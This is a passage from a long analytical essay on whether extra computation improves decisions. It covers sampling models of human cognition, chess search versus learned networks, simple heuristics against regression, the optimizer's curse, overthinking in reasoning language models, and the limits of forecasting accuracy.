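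Averaged over a crowd, these simple answers fitted Griffiths and Tenenbaum's data better than the Bayesian model for six of the eight quantities. They did badly on life spans, predicting that 96-year-olds would live to nearly 125, until Mozer and colleagues reduced the 30% to 3%. Mozer and colleagues conclude that the crowd may be well informed while each person has only a "crude and impoverished" picture of the world. If matching the data had taken 20 samples per person, they would have accepted that this was much the same as Bayesian reasoning, but it took only two, which they consider a different kind of thinking. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, similarly denies that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality on any reasonable understanding of "approximation".

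In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) tested the two-memory model by asking 35 people for 20 predictions about each of eight quantities. After the first prediction, each question depended on the previous answer. If a participant predicted that a man would live to 80, the computer later asked her to predict the life span of a man whose current age it had picked at random between 0 and 80. A participant who remembers only two life spans will soon settle on the shorter one and keep repeating it. If she instead knows the whole distribution and draws a new sample each time, her answers will keep varying and will eventually reproduce the distribution she has in mind.

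Lewandowsky and colleagues compared both models with the answers from the last ten rounds, for the six quantities they could check. The Bayesian model's average error was 11.10, and the two-memory model's was 30.13. These averages mix minutes, years and millions of dollars, and film earnings account for much of the difference. Without them, the errors fall to 6.4 and 11.1, and the two-memory model is slightly better for poems and life spans. The experiment is good evidence that people know more than two examples of most of these things. It doesn't show that they use more than one sample at a time, because the version of the Bayesian model that fitted well draws a single sample for each answer.

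Faster thinking can improve a person's answers if she knows the whole distribution of baking times but consults only one sample. It won't help if she knows only two baking times, because she needs to see more cakes. Vul and colleagues found it hard to tell these cases apart when they asked people several times to estimate the price of a product, such as a diamond ring. Each person's guesses varied less than real prices do, either because she believed prices fell in a narrow range or because she kept reusing the same few samples. The researchers suspect that people reuse samples, partly because people with less working memory in another study gave second guesses that were less like their first.

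## On which problems does extra computing keep paying?

The driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel gets most of the benefit of thinking by imagining a single morning. On many other problems, further thought can help more. The gain from a thousand times more compute depends on how the returns change as compute increases, and we can calculate it for a few simple problems.

### A thousandfold increase on four problems

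Four people each use one unit of compute for every item they examine. A chess player examines positions to see as many turns ahead as she can. A basketball scout examines men whose heights follow a bell curve and wants the tallest. An investor examines projects that each return at least $1, and the chance that a project returns more than *x* dollars is 1/*x*². Someone who has forgotten the nine-digit code to a safe tries one code after another.

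| Things examined | Turns the player sees ahead | Scout's best, in standard deviations above average | Investor's best project | Chance of opening the safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 | $56 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 4.9 | $1,772 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 6.1 | $56,050 | 100% |

The chess player has roughly 30 legal moves in an average position, according to Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. She has to examine 30 positions to look one turn ahead, 900 to look two turns ahead and 27,000 to look three turns ahead. Each turn costs 30 times as much as the one before, so a thousandfold increase adds

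$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 30} \approx 2.03$$

turns, whatever budget she started with. Chess programs do better by skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice. At best this doubles the depth they can reach, and the same increase then adds about four turns. In a game with only two moves per turn, even a plain search would gain ten. The value of the extra turns also varies. They can win the game if the opponent has set a trap just beyond the point where the player used to stop, and they may change nothing in a quiet position.

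For the scout and the investor, the best of *n* draws is usually about as extreme as a value that turns up once in *n* draws. On a bell curve, values become rarer very quickly as they get more extreme. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of a thousand is about 198 cm and the tallest of a million about 209 cm. The tallest of a billion would be less than 9 cm taller than the tallest of a million.

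The investor's payoffs have a heavy tail. Doubling a payoff makes it only four times rarer, so a payoff a thousand times rarer is √1000, or about 32, times larger. Her best project's payoff therefore grows about 32-fold with every thousandfold increase in the number of projects she examines. But each additional project adds less on average than the one before, so she should stop at some point if examining projects takes any time or money. If the chance of exceeding *x* were 1/*x*³ instead of 1/*x*², a thousandfold increase would make her best payoff only 10 times larger, and with 1/*x*⁴ it would be less than 6 times larger.

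These calculations assume that the scout and the investor can tell which draw is best. They also require knowing the shape of the tail, and an investor can learn very little about a one-in-a-million project from twenty projects. Real payoffs can't grow forever, so a tail that looks heavy in the range people have sampled may be thinner beyond it.

The person at the safe gets nothing until she finds the code. Her chance of success rises in proportion to the number of codes she tries, and further computing has no benefit once the safe is open. The benefit of a thousandfold increase in computing therefore depends on how many codes are possible. Going from a million tries to a billion guarantees that she opens this safe, but if the code had twelve digits, she would still have a 99.9% chance of failing.

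The returns look smoother if she has many safes. Suppose she owns twelve, the first with a one-digit code, the second with a two-digit code, and so on up to twelve digits. A thousand tries at each will certainly open three of them, a million will open six, and a billion will open nine. Each safe is all or nothing, but every thousandfold increase in tries opens three more. Whether those three are worth the extra tries depends on what is in them.

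### When a bigger budget calls for a different strategy

Computer scientists describe returns like these with performance profiles. A user can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any time and still get an answer, usually a better one the longer she has waited. The algorithm's performance profile plots the expected quality of its answer against time. The driver's average accuracy after *k* samples is a performance profile for the strategy of going with the majority.

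*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to manage systems made of several anytime algorithms, for problems where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the cost. A designer who knows how each algorithm's output improves with computing time can give the next second to the one that will improve the final result most.

A performance profile shows how well one strategy does at each computing budget, and the returns curve shows the result of the best strategy at each budget. The best strategy changes where two profiles cross.

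Suppose a clerk has a shuffled pile of 1,000 record cards and has to find as many requested cards as she can. If she looks through the pile each time, finding a card takes about 500 steps. She could instead sort the pile, which takes about 10,000 steps, and then find any card in about 10 steps by repeatedly halving the range where it could be.

| Steps available | Cards found without sorting | Cards found after sorting |
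|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 499,000 |

With 5,000 steps, she shouldn't sort. With a thousand times more steps, she could sort and find nearly 50,000 times as many cards, provided there are that many requests. Sorting becomes the better method at about 10,200 steps. Someone who watched her make perfect use of 5,000 steps might predict only a thousand times as many cards, because nothing in her behaviour below 10,200 steps shows how much better sorting would be above that point.

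How a program divides its compute can also matter. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish, a leading chess program, in two ways. In one, it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. In the other, it had 1.5 seconds per position and could divide the time freely among the moves. Stockfish reached an Elo rating of 2711 with the equal division and 2935 with the free one. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 78% for the stronger version, counting a draw as half a win. The free search can abandon bad moves early and use the time where it might change the choice.

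An agent that doesn't know the profiles has to guess when to change strategy. Aenugu suggests that it track its progress per unit of computation and look for a new approach when that rate stays low. This could work for the clerk if she is tired of searching the same pile. But she finds no cards while she sorts, so if she judged sorting by the same measure, she would give up before it helped. The person at the safe also makes no visible progress until the last try, even when trying codes is the best she can do.

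### Do language models change strategy as problems grow?

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for a change of strategy in language models. Their puzzles work like a panel of switches and a lamp. Two of the switches control the lamp by a known rule, for example that both must be on. The model sees the position of every switch in a series of trials, along with whether the lamp was lit, and has to work out which two switches matter.

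A model can test one pair of switches at a time against the trials until it finds a pair that fits, or it can take one trial at a time and cross out all the pairs it rules out. Testing pairs requires little memory, while elimination requires a running record of the pairs still possible. In the worst case, both take about the same number of steps.

Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 switches and ten different rules, and tested four models on them. Two of the models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The other two, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct, are their ordinary counterparts, which also write out steps before answering.

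With three switches there are three pairs, and the models mostly tested the pairs one by one. As the number of switches grew towards 16, which make 120 pairs, the models used elimination more. When they had more trials than they needed, they shifted slightly back to testing pairs.

The exceptions were XOR, where the lamp lights when exactly one of the two switches is on, and XNOR, where it lights when both are in the same position. On these puzzles, the DeepSeek models shifted only partly towards elimination, and the Qwen models almost always kept testing pairs.

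Hu and colleagues explain the exception by arguing that elimination is less efficient for these rules. Suppose 8 of the 16 switches are on and the lamp is lit. If the rule is "both on", the model can discard the 8 switches that are off, and 28 pairs remain. If the rule is "exactly one on", 64 pairs remain and every switch belongs to some of them, so the model has to keep track of pairs instead of a short list of switches. But an unlit lamp rules out only 28 of the 120 pairs under "both on", and 64 under "exactly one on". The exception may therefore have more to do with having to track pairs than with how quickly they are ruled out.

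DeepSeek R1's accuracy stayed nearly perfect for every rule. V3 did worse on XOR and XNOR as the number of switches grew, and when the researchers told it to give only the answer, its accuracy soon fell to chance or even to zero. The two V3 conditions differ only in how much the model writes before answering, so they are good evidence that some inference-time compute helps greatly on these puzzles. But they cover only two amounts of compute, so they can't show where the benefit stops.

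The researchers used another language model, Kimi K2, to classify the strategies in the responses. Its labels matched theirs on 86 of the 100 responses they had labelled by hand. Even perfect classification would reflect only what the models wrote, which may differ from the computation that produced their answers. The number of switches and trials also explained only a small part of the variation in strategy. The best statistical model had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

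Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from inference-time scaling itself. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that models use different strategies on different puzzles in a somewhat sensible way. It varied the size of the problem but not the budget or price of compute. To show that switching strategies was resource-rational, researchers would have to make models use each strategy on the same puzzles and compare accuracy and reasoning length. The models may simply have learned from human writing that people deal with long lists by crossing things out. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning might reflect the models' difficulty in keeping track of intermediate results rather than a decision to spend more effort.

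### Computing before the choice arrives

The clerk could also sort her cards the night before. She would do the same work, but the first person to ask for a card would get it in 10 steps instead of 500. Similarly, training a neural network uses a great deal of compute in advance to produce a heuristic that is quick to use.

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues took ten million human chess games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing, or about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, the largest network estimates the value of each legal move and takes the highest, without examining the opponent's replies.

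This network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have memorised the solutions, since only about 1% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. It was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the 2895 rating grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label for such networks, because online ratings are much higher than ratings for games at a real board and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

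Preparation on this scale is worthwhile only if someone uses the result many times. In the same 24 years, Stockfish could have chosen about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, enough to play one side in nearly 13 million forty-move games. The network was also rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data.

A learned heuristic may fail when the problem changes. Chess960 has nearly the same rules as chess but shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the play of the network it tests drops towards amateur level in Chess960. Search should suffer less from an unfamiliar starting position because it works out consequences from the rules.

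Later networks get more out of each evaluation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a network designed around the geometry of the board and trained on games that Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, had played against itself with search. The new network rates 2374 when it chooses each move with a single evaluation. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rates 2299 and uses 56 times as much computation per move. An older Leela network of nearly the same size as the new one rates 2168 even when it evaluates the result of every legal move, which takes 33 times as much computation. In these comparisons, improving the network beforehand did more for playing strength than a large increase in computation per move.

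Miłosz and colleagues trained the new network further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. A version trained on puzzles alone improved most on puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in games. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, it had ranked the winning move second. Even a short search among its top-ranked moves might have found many of these winning moves.

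The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, on a list whose ratings aren't comparable with those above. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into Leela's search, the program gained over 100 points at each of three time limits. A good learned heuristic makes search more effective by reducing the time wasted on bad moves.

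### The same player with more time

To isolate what extra thinking adds, we would vary only the amount of thinking and keep the player and the problem the same. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) come close to this with people in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They studied millions of positions from online amateur chess games in which each player had three minutes for the whole game. They used only positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play, so they could identify every blunder, a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

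Players blundered much more often when they had almost no time left, but beyond about ten seconds the blunder rate hardly fell as the remaining time increased. The difficulty of the position mattered far more. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty as β, the proportion of legal moves that are blunders. Among players of similar skill, those with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than those who had over a minute but faced a position with β higher by 0.2.

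Skill mattered less than difficulty too. The overall pattern roughly fits a simple rule in which a player is *w* times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder:

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{w - (w-1)\beta}$$

The value of *w* was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for top tournament players in a separate set of games. When half the legal moves are blunders, the rule predicts that amateurs will blunder about 6% of the time and top players 1%. When nine-tenths are blunders, the predicted rates rise to 38% and 8%.

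Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict whether a player would blunder, using equal numbers of blunders and safe moves so that guessing would be right half the time. Measures of difficulty alone gave 75% accuracy, the players' ratings 55%, and the time left 53%. Ratings and time added nothing once the difficulty was known. Among choices made in the same position, ratings gave 62% accuracy and time 54%.

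The data measure how much time players had left, not how long they thought about the move, so they don't show that thinking for more than a few seconds is useless in these endings. Someone with a minute left may move in two seconds to save the rest for later. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position, probably because they took longer when they didn't know what to do. Nobody assigned the times at random, and players who still have plenty of time near the end of a game may differ from those who don't. Extra time reduced errors proportionally more for stronger players, as we'd expect if they know better how to use it.

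Researchers can vary how much computing a chess program uses while keeping the program itself the same. Ruoss and colleagues tested two programs with and without search, at three levels of computing. At the lowest level, the program evaluates the position once and plays the move its network rates highest. At the middle level, it evaluates the position after each legal move, about 30 positions in all. At the highest level, it runs 400 simulations, each of which adds roughly one new position to a search tree.

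| Program | 1 evaluation | About 30 evaluations | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela gained 126 points from the first increase, which was about 30-fold, and 440 from the second, which was only about 13-fold. AlphaZero shows the same pattern. The second increase made a different strategy possible. With 30 evaluations, a program can consider each of its own moves but none of the replies. A plain search of two turns would need 900 evaluations, so 400 wouldn't be enough, but a search guided by the network can follow a few promising lines much further. (The first increase is a less clean comparison, because it also changes which of the network's outputs chooses the move.)

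Monroe and colleagues' network gives a more recent comparison at the lower end. It rates 2374 with one evaluation per move and 2466 with one evaluation for each legal move, which they estimate takes about 20 times as much computing. The 92-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against the single-evaluation version.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) varied the search budget of a language model they had trained on board games. They report that it reached grandmaster level in chess when it guided a search of roughly 100 to 1,000 simulations per move. AlphaZero used around 10,000, and traditional programs examine up to millions of positions. They also trained the model to write out a search within its own answer, and its strength "scales smoothly" with the search budget. The searches in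 its training data considered only two to five moves at a time and looked at most three levels deep, so the result is weak evidence about budgets thousands of times larger.

How quickly returns diminish also depends on what the researchers measure. Leela solved 95.9% of the puzzles with about 30 evaluations and 99.6% with 400 simulations, so further search could add at most 0.4 percentage points. Leela still had much room to improve against strong opponents, since Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, rated 77 points higher than Leela with 400 simulations.

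## When does more computing add nothing or make decisions worse?

The returns curve V(c) never falls, because an agent can always leave extra compute unused. It can be flat, though, if the agent lacks information that thinking can't supply. An agent can also fall below its curve by using the extra compute badly, and then more thinking makes its decisions worse. A quick rule may beat a long calculation in either situation, so we have to know the reason before we can say what a mind with more compute would do.

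### Rules that ignore information

Ecological rationality, the view that a heuristic succeeds because it fits its environment, offers the best case for keeping heuristics however much compute one has. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) reject the assumption that heuristics always give up accuracy to save effort. They argue that in some situations complex strategies would gain people nothing, "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero".

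Tallying and take-the-best are rules for judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. Both use cues, which are facts that bear on the answer, for example whether a city has a team in the top football league. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city. Take-the-best checks the cues in order, starting with the one that has been right most often, and decides by the first cue alone on which the cities differ.

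Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared both rules with multiple regression, which gives each cue its own weight. Across 20 data sets, regression fitted the cases it had learned from better than tallying did, but both rules predicted new cases better than regression. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while tallying and regression used 7.7. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do worse by 5 to 10 percentage points.

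Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = (\text{bias})^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a café owner uses past records to forecast how many customers will come each day. Bias is how far off her forecasts would be on average, across all the records she could have collected. Variance is how much her forecasts depend on which records she collected. Noise is the chance variation in the number of customers, which she can't predict by any method.

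Suppose the true average for each day of the week typically differs from the overall average by 5 customers, and chance moves any single day's count by about 20. She can forecast every day with the overall average, or forecast each day of the week with its own average. The table gives squared bias plus variance for each method. It excludes noise, which would add another 400 to every figure.

| Weeks of records | Overall average | Separate daily averages |
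|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 + 14 = 39 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| 14 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 0 + 29 = 29 |
| 52 | 25 + 1 = 26 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

After four weeks she should ignore the day of the week, even though it matters, because an average of only four Mondays reflects chance more than any real difference between Mondays and other days. Separate averages for each day become as accurate after about 14 weeks. A supercomputer wouldn't help, since it would get the same averages from the same records. The difference in accuracy is also small. Including random daily variation, her typical error after four weeks is 21.0 customers if she ignores the day and 22.4 if she uses separate averages, and it would still be 20 if she knew the true averages.

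The problem persists when the world changes. If a new office block opens nearby, the café's old records lose much of their value, and the owner again has only a few weeks of useful data. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) stress in *Homo heuristicus and the bias–variance dilemma* that organisms make inferences from limited observations of an environment that may be changing.

### How often the simple rules win

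In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann ran a larger comparison on 63 data sets from fields as different as medicine and sports. Each method learned from half of the objects in a data set and then compared pairs from the other half.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision trees | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| The single best cue | 73.4% |
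| Tallying | 72.5% |

With this much data, the two methods that can combine many cues were the most accurate, but they beat take-the-best by only a few tenths of a percentage point. When the methods had only a few examples to learn from, tallying was generally the most accurate, partly because a learner needs very little experience to tell which way a cue points. If a cue is right 80% of the time, a learner who has seen one informative example will get its direction right 80% of the time and decide correctly 68% of the time, compared with a maximum of 80% for that cue.

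Şimşek and Buckmann also used the same data to test extra computing directly. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its own record. A "greedy" version recalculates the remaining cues' records after choosing each cue, using only the cases that are still undecided. The extra computing made no difference to predictions at any stage of learning in 22 data sets. In 35, it made predictions worse at some stage and never better. In four, it made them better at some stage and never worse, and in the other two it made them worse early and better later.

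All of these methods run in moments on an ordinary computer, so the comparisons can't show what an agent would gain from the best use of a thousand times more compute. The forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982 offer a longer record. Entrants predict large numbers of business and economic time series. In the early competitions, simple methods such as exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent values, did about as well as elaborate ones or better. In 2018 the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, although entries that relied on machine learning alone did poorly. In 2020 the task was to forecast Walmart's sales, and machine learning took the top places. These later winners learned from many series at once, so they could pick up regularities that a single short series doesn't reveal.

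### Between the rule and the regression

The café owner can also blend her daily averages with the overall average. After four weeks, her best forecast for Mondays gives 23% of the weight to the Monday average and 77% to the overall average. Its error is 34, compared with 39 for the overall average alone and 100 for the Monday average alone. After 14 weeks, the best blend is half and half and has an error of 16, while each average alone has an error of 29. Even after a year, a blend is slightly better than the daily averages alone.

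Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, make the same point about Gigerenzer's heuristics. They begin with ridge regression, which chooses the weights **w** for the cues by minimising

$$\lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{X}\mathbf{w} \rVert^2 + \theta\, \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the known cases, where **X** holds the cues and **y** the outcomes. The second penalises large weights. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, that the weights are probably small. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression.

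Parpart and colleagues then assume that the learner knows in advance which way each cue points, and they make the prior stronger without limit. All the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios matter in choosing between two options, so the result is tallying. Someone who tallies therefore behaves as if she were so sure that all cues matter equally that no evidence could change her mind. A second model, whose prior plays down any overlap between cues, becomes take-the-best as that prior grows stronger without limit.

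A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20 data sets that had established the heuristics' reputation, whether the model learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. Ordinary regression even predicted better than tallying when both were given the direction of each cue, which suggests that regression had done worse in earlier tests partly because it got some directions wrong. In a separate analysis of house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 comparisons but worse after 100.

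I. J. Good, a statistician whom Gigerenzer and Brighton mention as an opponent, argued in 1967 that leaving recorded observations unused is irrational. Parpart and colleagues similarly conclude that ignoring information is rarely if ever optimal. This is a good answer to the claim that an unlimited mind would throw information away, but a weaker one to the claim that people do well to ignore it, because the best strength for the prior varies and nobody tells the learner what it is. Parpart and colleagues found it by checking accuracy on the test cases.

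The café owner has the same difficulty. To find the best blend, she has to know that the days typically differ by about 5 customers. If she thinks they differ by 20, she will put 82% of the weight on her daily averages after four weeks, and her error will be 73, nearly twice what she'd get by ignoring the day of the week. More compute won't correct that belief if she uses it only to calculate the consequences more exactly. It could help her find a better estimate if she used it to test many blends on records she had held back or, better, to study the records of a thousand other cafés. Even with unlimited compute, she might do little better than the heuristic if she had only four weeks of records and no idea how much weekdays matter.

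### A cost that remains when computing is free

In the preprint *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) argues, mostly on theoretical grounds, that further inference can have a drawback "even with unlimited computation". He considers an agent who doesn't know how far to trust her evidence. Each cue she uses tells her something about the world but also shifts her beliefs about how reliable her evidence is, and the size of that shift counts against using the cue. Since each further cue tells her less about the world, the drawback can outweigh the benefit after a few cues, and she should then stop. Under additional conditions, she makes exactly the choices that take-the-best would make.

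In Bogdan's model, the agent treats learning about her own reliability as a loss because she is trying to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. An agent who maximises expected utility, the standard used so far, has no reason to do this. Bogdan accepts that ordinary Bayesian models with the same kind of uncertainty don't generally lead to heuristics. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with free computation would make better decisions by stopping early. In the simplest version of the model, stopping after exactly one cue was strictly best in only 40 of the 1,875 combinations of settings that Bogdan tried.

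### Searching among overrated options

More compute also lets an agent consider more options, which can backfire if its estimates of their quality are noisy. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three projects that are all worth zero. An analyst's estimate of each is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if she picks that project, she should expect it to fall short of her estimate by 0.85. With 30 such projects the expected shortfall is about 2.0, and with a thousand it is about 3.2.

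The expected disappointment is smaller when some projects really are better than others. It is 0.54 when the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures. In that case, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time.

Considering more options may lead to a better choice even if it also makes the chosen option more overrated. Suppose the basketball scout from the previous section relies on reported heights, and the errors in the reports vary as much as men's heights do, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. The man with the greatest reported height on a list of a thousand will be listed at about 207 cm but will really be about 191 cm. On a list of a million, he will be listed at about 223 cm but will really be about 199 cm. The overestimate grows from 16 cm to 24 cm, but the scout still gets a player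 about 8 cm taller by searching the longer list.

More search makes the choice worse when a few options are badly mismeasured. Suppose the scout's list of heights is exact, except that one man in a thousand has his height mistyped as 275 cm when it is really 175 cm, the average. The table shows the average true height of the man the scout picks.

| Men on the list | Scout takes the tallest listed | Scout ignores anyone listed above 230 cm |
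|---|---|---|
| 10 | 186 cm | 186 cm |
| 100 | 191 cm | 193 cm |
| 1,000 | 183 cm | 198 cm |
| 10,000 | 175 cm | 202 cm |

Searching further helps the scout until she reaches about a hundred names. After that she mostly finds typing errors, and with 10,000 names she might as well pick a man at random. The second scout avoids this with a rule that takes almost no computing but depends on knowing how tall people get. Smith and Winkler similarly propose using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate according to how much the true values vary and how noisy the estimates are. If the errors produced believable heights, such as 205 cm, the scout couldn't tell from the list alone whether a particular man was tall or his height was mistyped, and she would have to measure him.

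### Reasoning past the right answer

Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experiments in which expert golfers putted better when they had only three seconds than when they had unlimited time. Language models that reason before answering can also do worse when they reason for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

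With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. When the researchers told it to reason at length, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the irrelevant probabilities and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning when the distraction was code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but the researchers got that figure by ranking several answers to the same question by length. R1 may have written more when its answer was already going wrong, much as the chess players in the previous section took longer over moves that turned out to be mistakes. The Claude results are better evidence because the researchers varied the amount of reasoning they requested.

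Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions became less accurate because they depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but hardly mattered in these data. Most of the decline disappeared when the prompt included other students' habits and grades. Like the café owner with the wrong idea about weekdays, the model needed evidence about which factors mattered more than it needed time to think. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so longer reasoning does not harm performance on every task.

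Studies from 2026 report declines on ordinary benchmarks too. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives results for a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 41.4% correctly with a budget of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments models write in), 55.6% with 10,000, and 53.1% with 16,000. At the largest of these budgets, it changed nearly three right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it corrected. The drop from 10,000 to 16,000 tokens is small, about five questions out of 198, but the extra tokens were clearly a poor use of compute because the model scored higher without them.

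*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger losses. Across six open models, final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the highest accuracy reached during reasoning. Some of that gap may be an optimizer's curse, because picking the highest of many noisy estimates makes the best stopping point look better than it was. Most of the later steps changed nothing. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) similarly finds that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after their answer had stopped changing.

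Drawing more samples can also make decisions worse. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 3.7% when it answered each question several times and gave the most common answer. The paper suggests that the model second-guesses itself, but a simpler mechanism could have the same effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts at a question and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. The majority answer is then right 32% of the time with five attempts and only 2% with 99. The driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel gained from extra samples because her beliefs were sound. If she had wrongly thought the tunnel was usually faster, more samples would have made her choose it more often.

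Training can remove some of these problems. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. The untrained model's performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and after standard training, longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

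It is less clear whether the newest models still get worse with more reasoning. The 2026 studies of reasoning length mostly used open models released in 2025. Bogdan's experiment included two frontier systems among its seven models and varied how many steps they wrote before answering. On questions about one-off forecasts, unfamiliar scenarios, moral dilemmas and strategic uncertainty, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Comparable questions with definite answers showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger open models, in the same direction but inconclusive in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Some of the questions also have no settled answer, so a drop in "accuracy" on them depends on what the scorers count as a good answer. One of Bogdan's examples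 is how to decide which of two patients should get the only ventilator.

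## Are people near the ceiling anywhere, and does a small lead over them matter?

If people are already close to the best possible result, an agent with far more compute may do only slightly better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are that close in forecasting and persuasion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where speed matters a great deal. But they expect such a large gap in relatively few real tasks. In many others, they argue, people already perform near the limit, because the outcome is partly random and most of the remaining error is "irreducible".

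Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The prediction covers "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". A fair test would therefore compare AI with trained people, preferably in teams with some software, and the people they try to persuade should have something to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how big a lead would be meaningful, and they admit it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience.

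### How much room a forecast leaves

Researchers often grade a forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the available evidence justifies a probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, her score will average

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

Suppose the evidence justifies an 80% chance that a government will survive a vote. A perfect forecaster says 80% and has an average squared error, or Brier score, of 0.16, while someone who says 70% averages 0.17. Better thinking can remove only the extra 0.01, because the other 0.16 comes from uncertainty that the evidence doesn't resolve.

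Two forecasters can therefore have similar scores even if their probabilities are quite far apart. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of evidence from the forecasting site Metaculus and elsewhere, reports that they scored 0.081 on one benchmark, while the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, that gap of 0.02 would mean GPT-4.5's probabilities were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

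How much error is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that an AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Metaculus question. The answer is less predictable for someone who can't read them.

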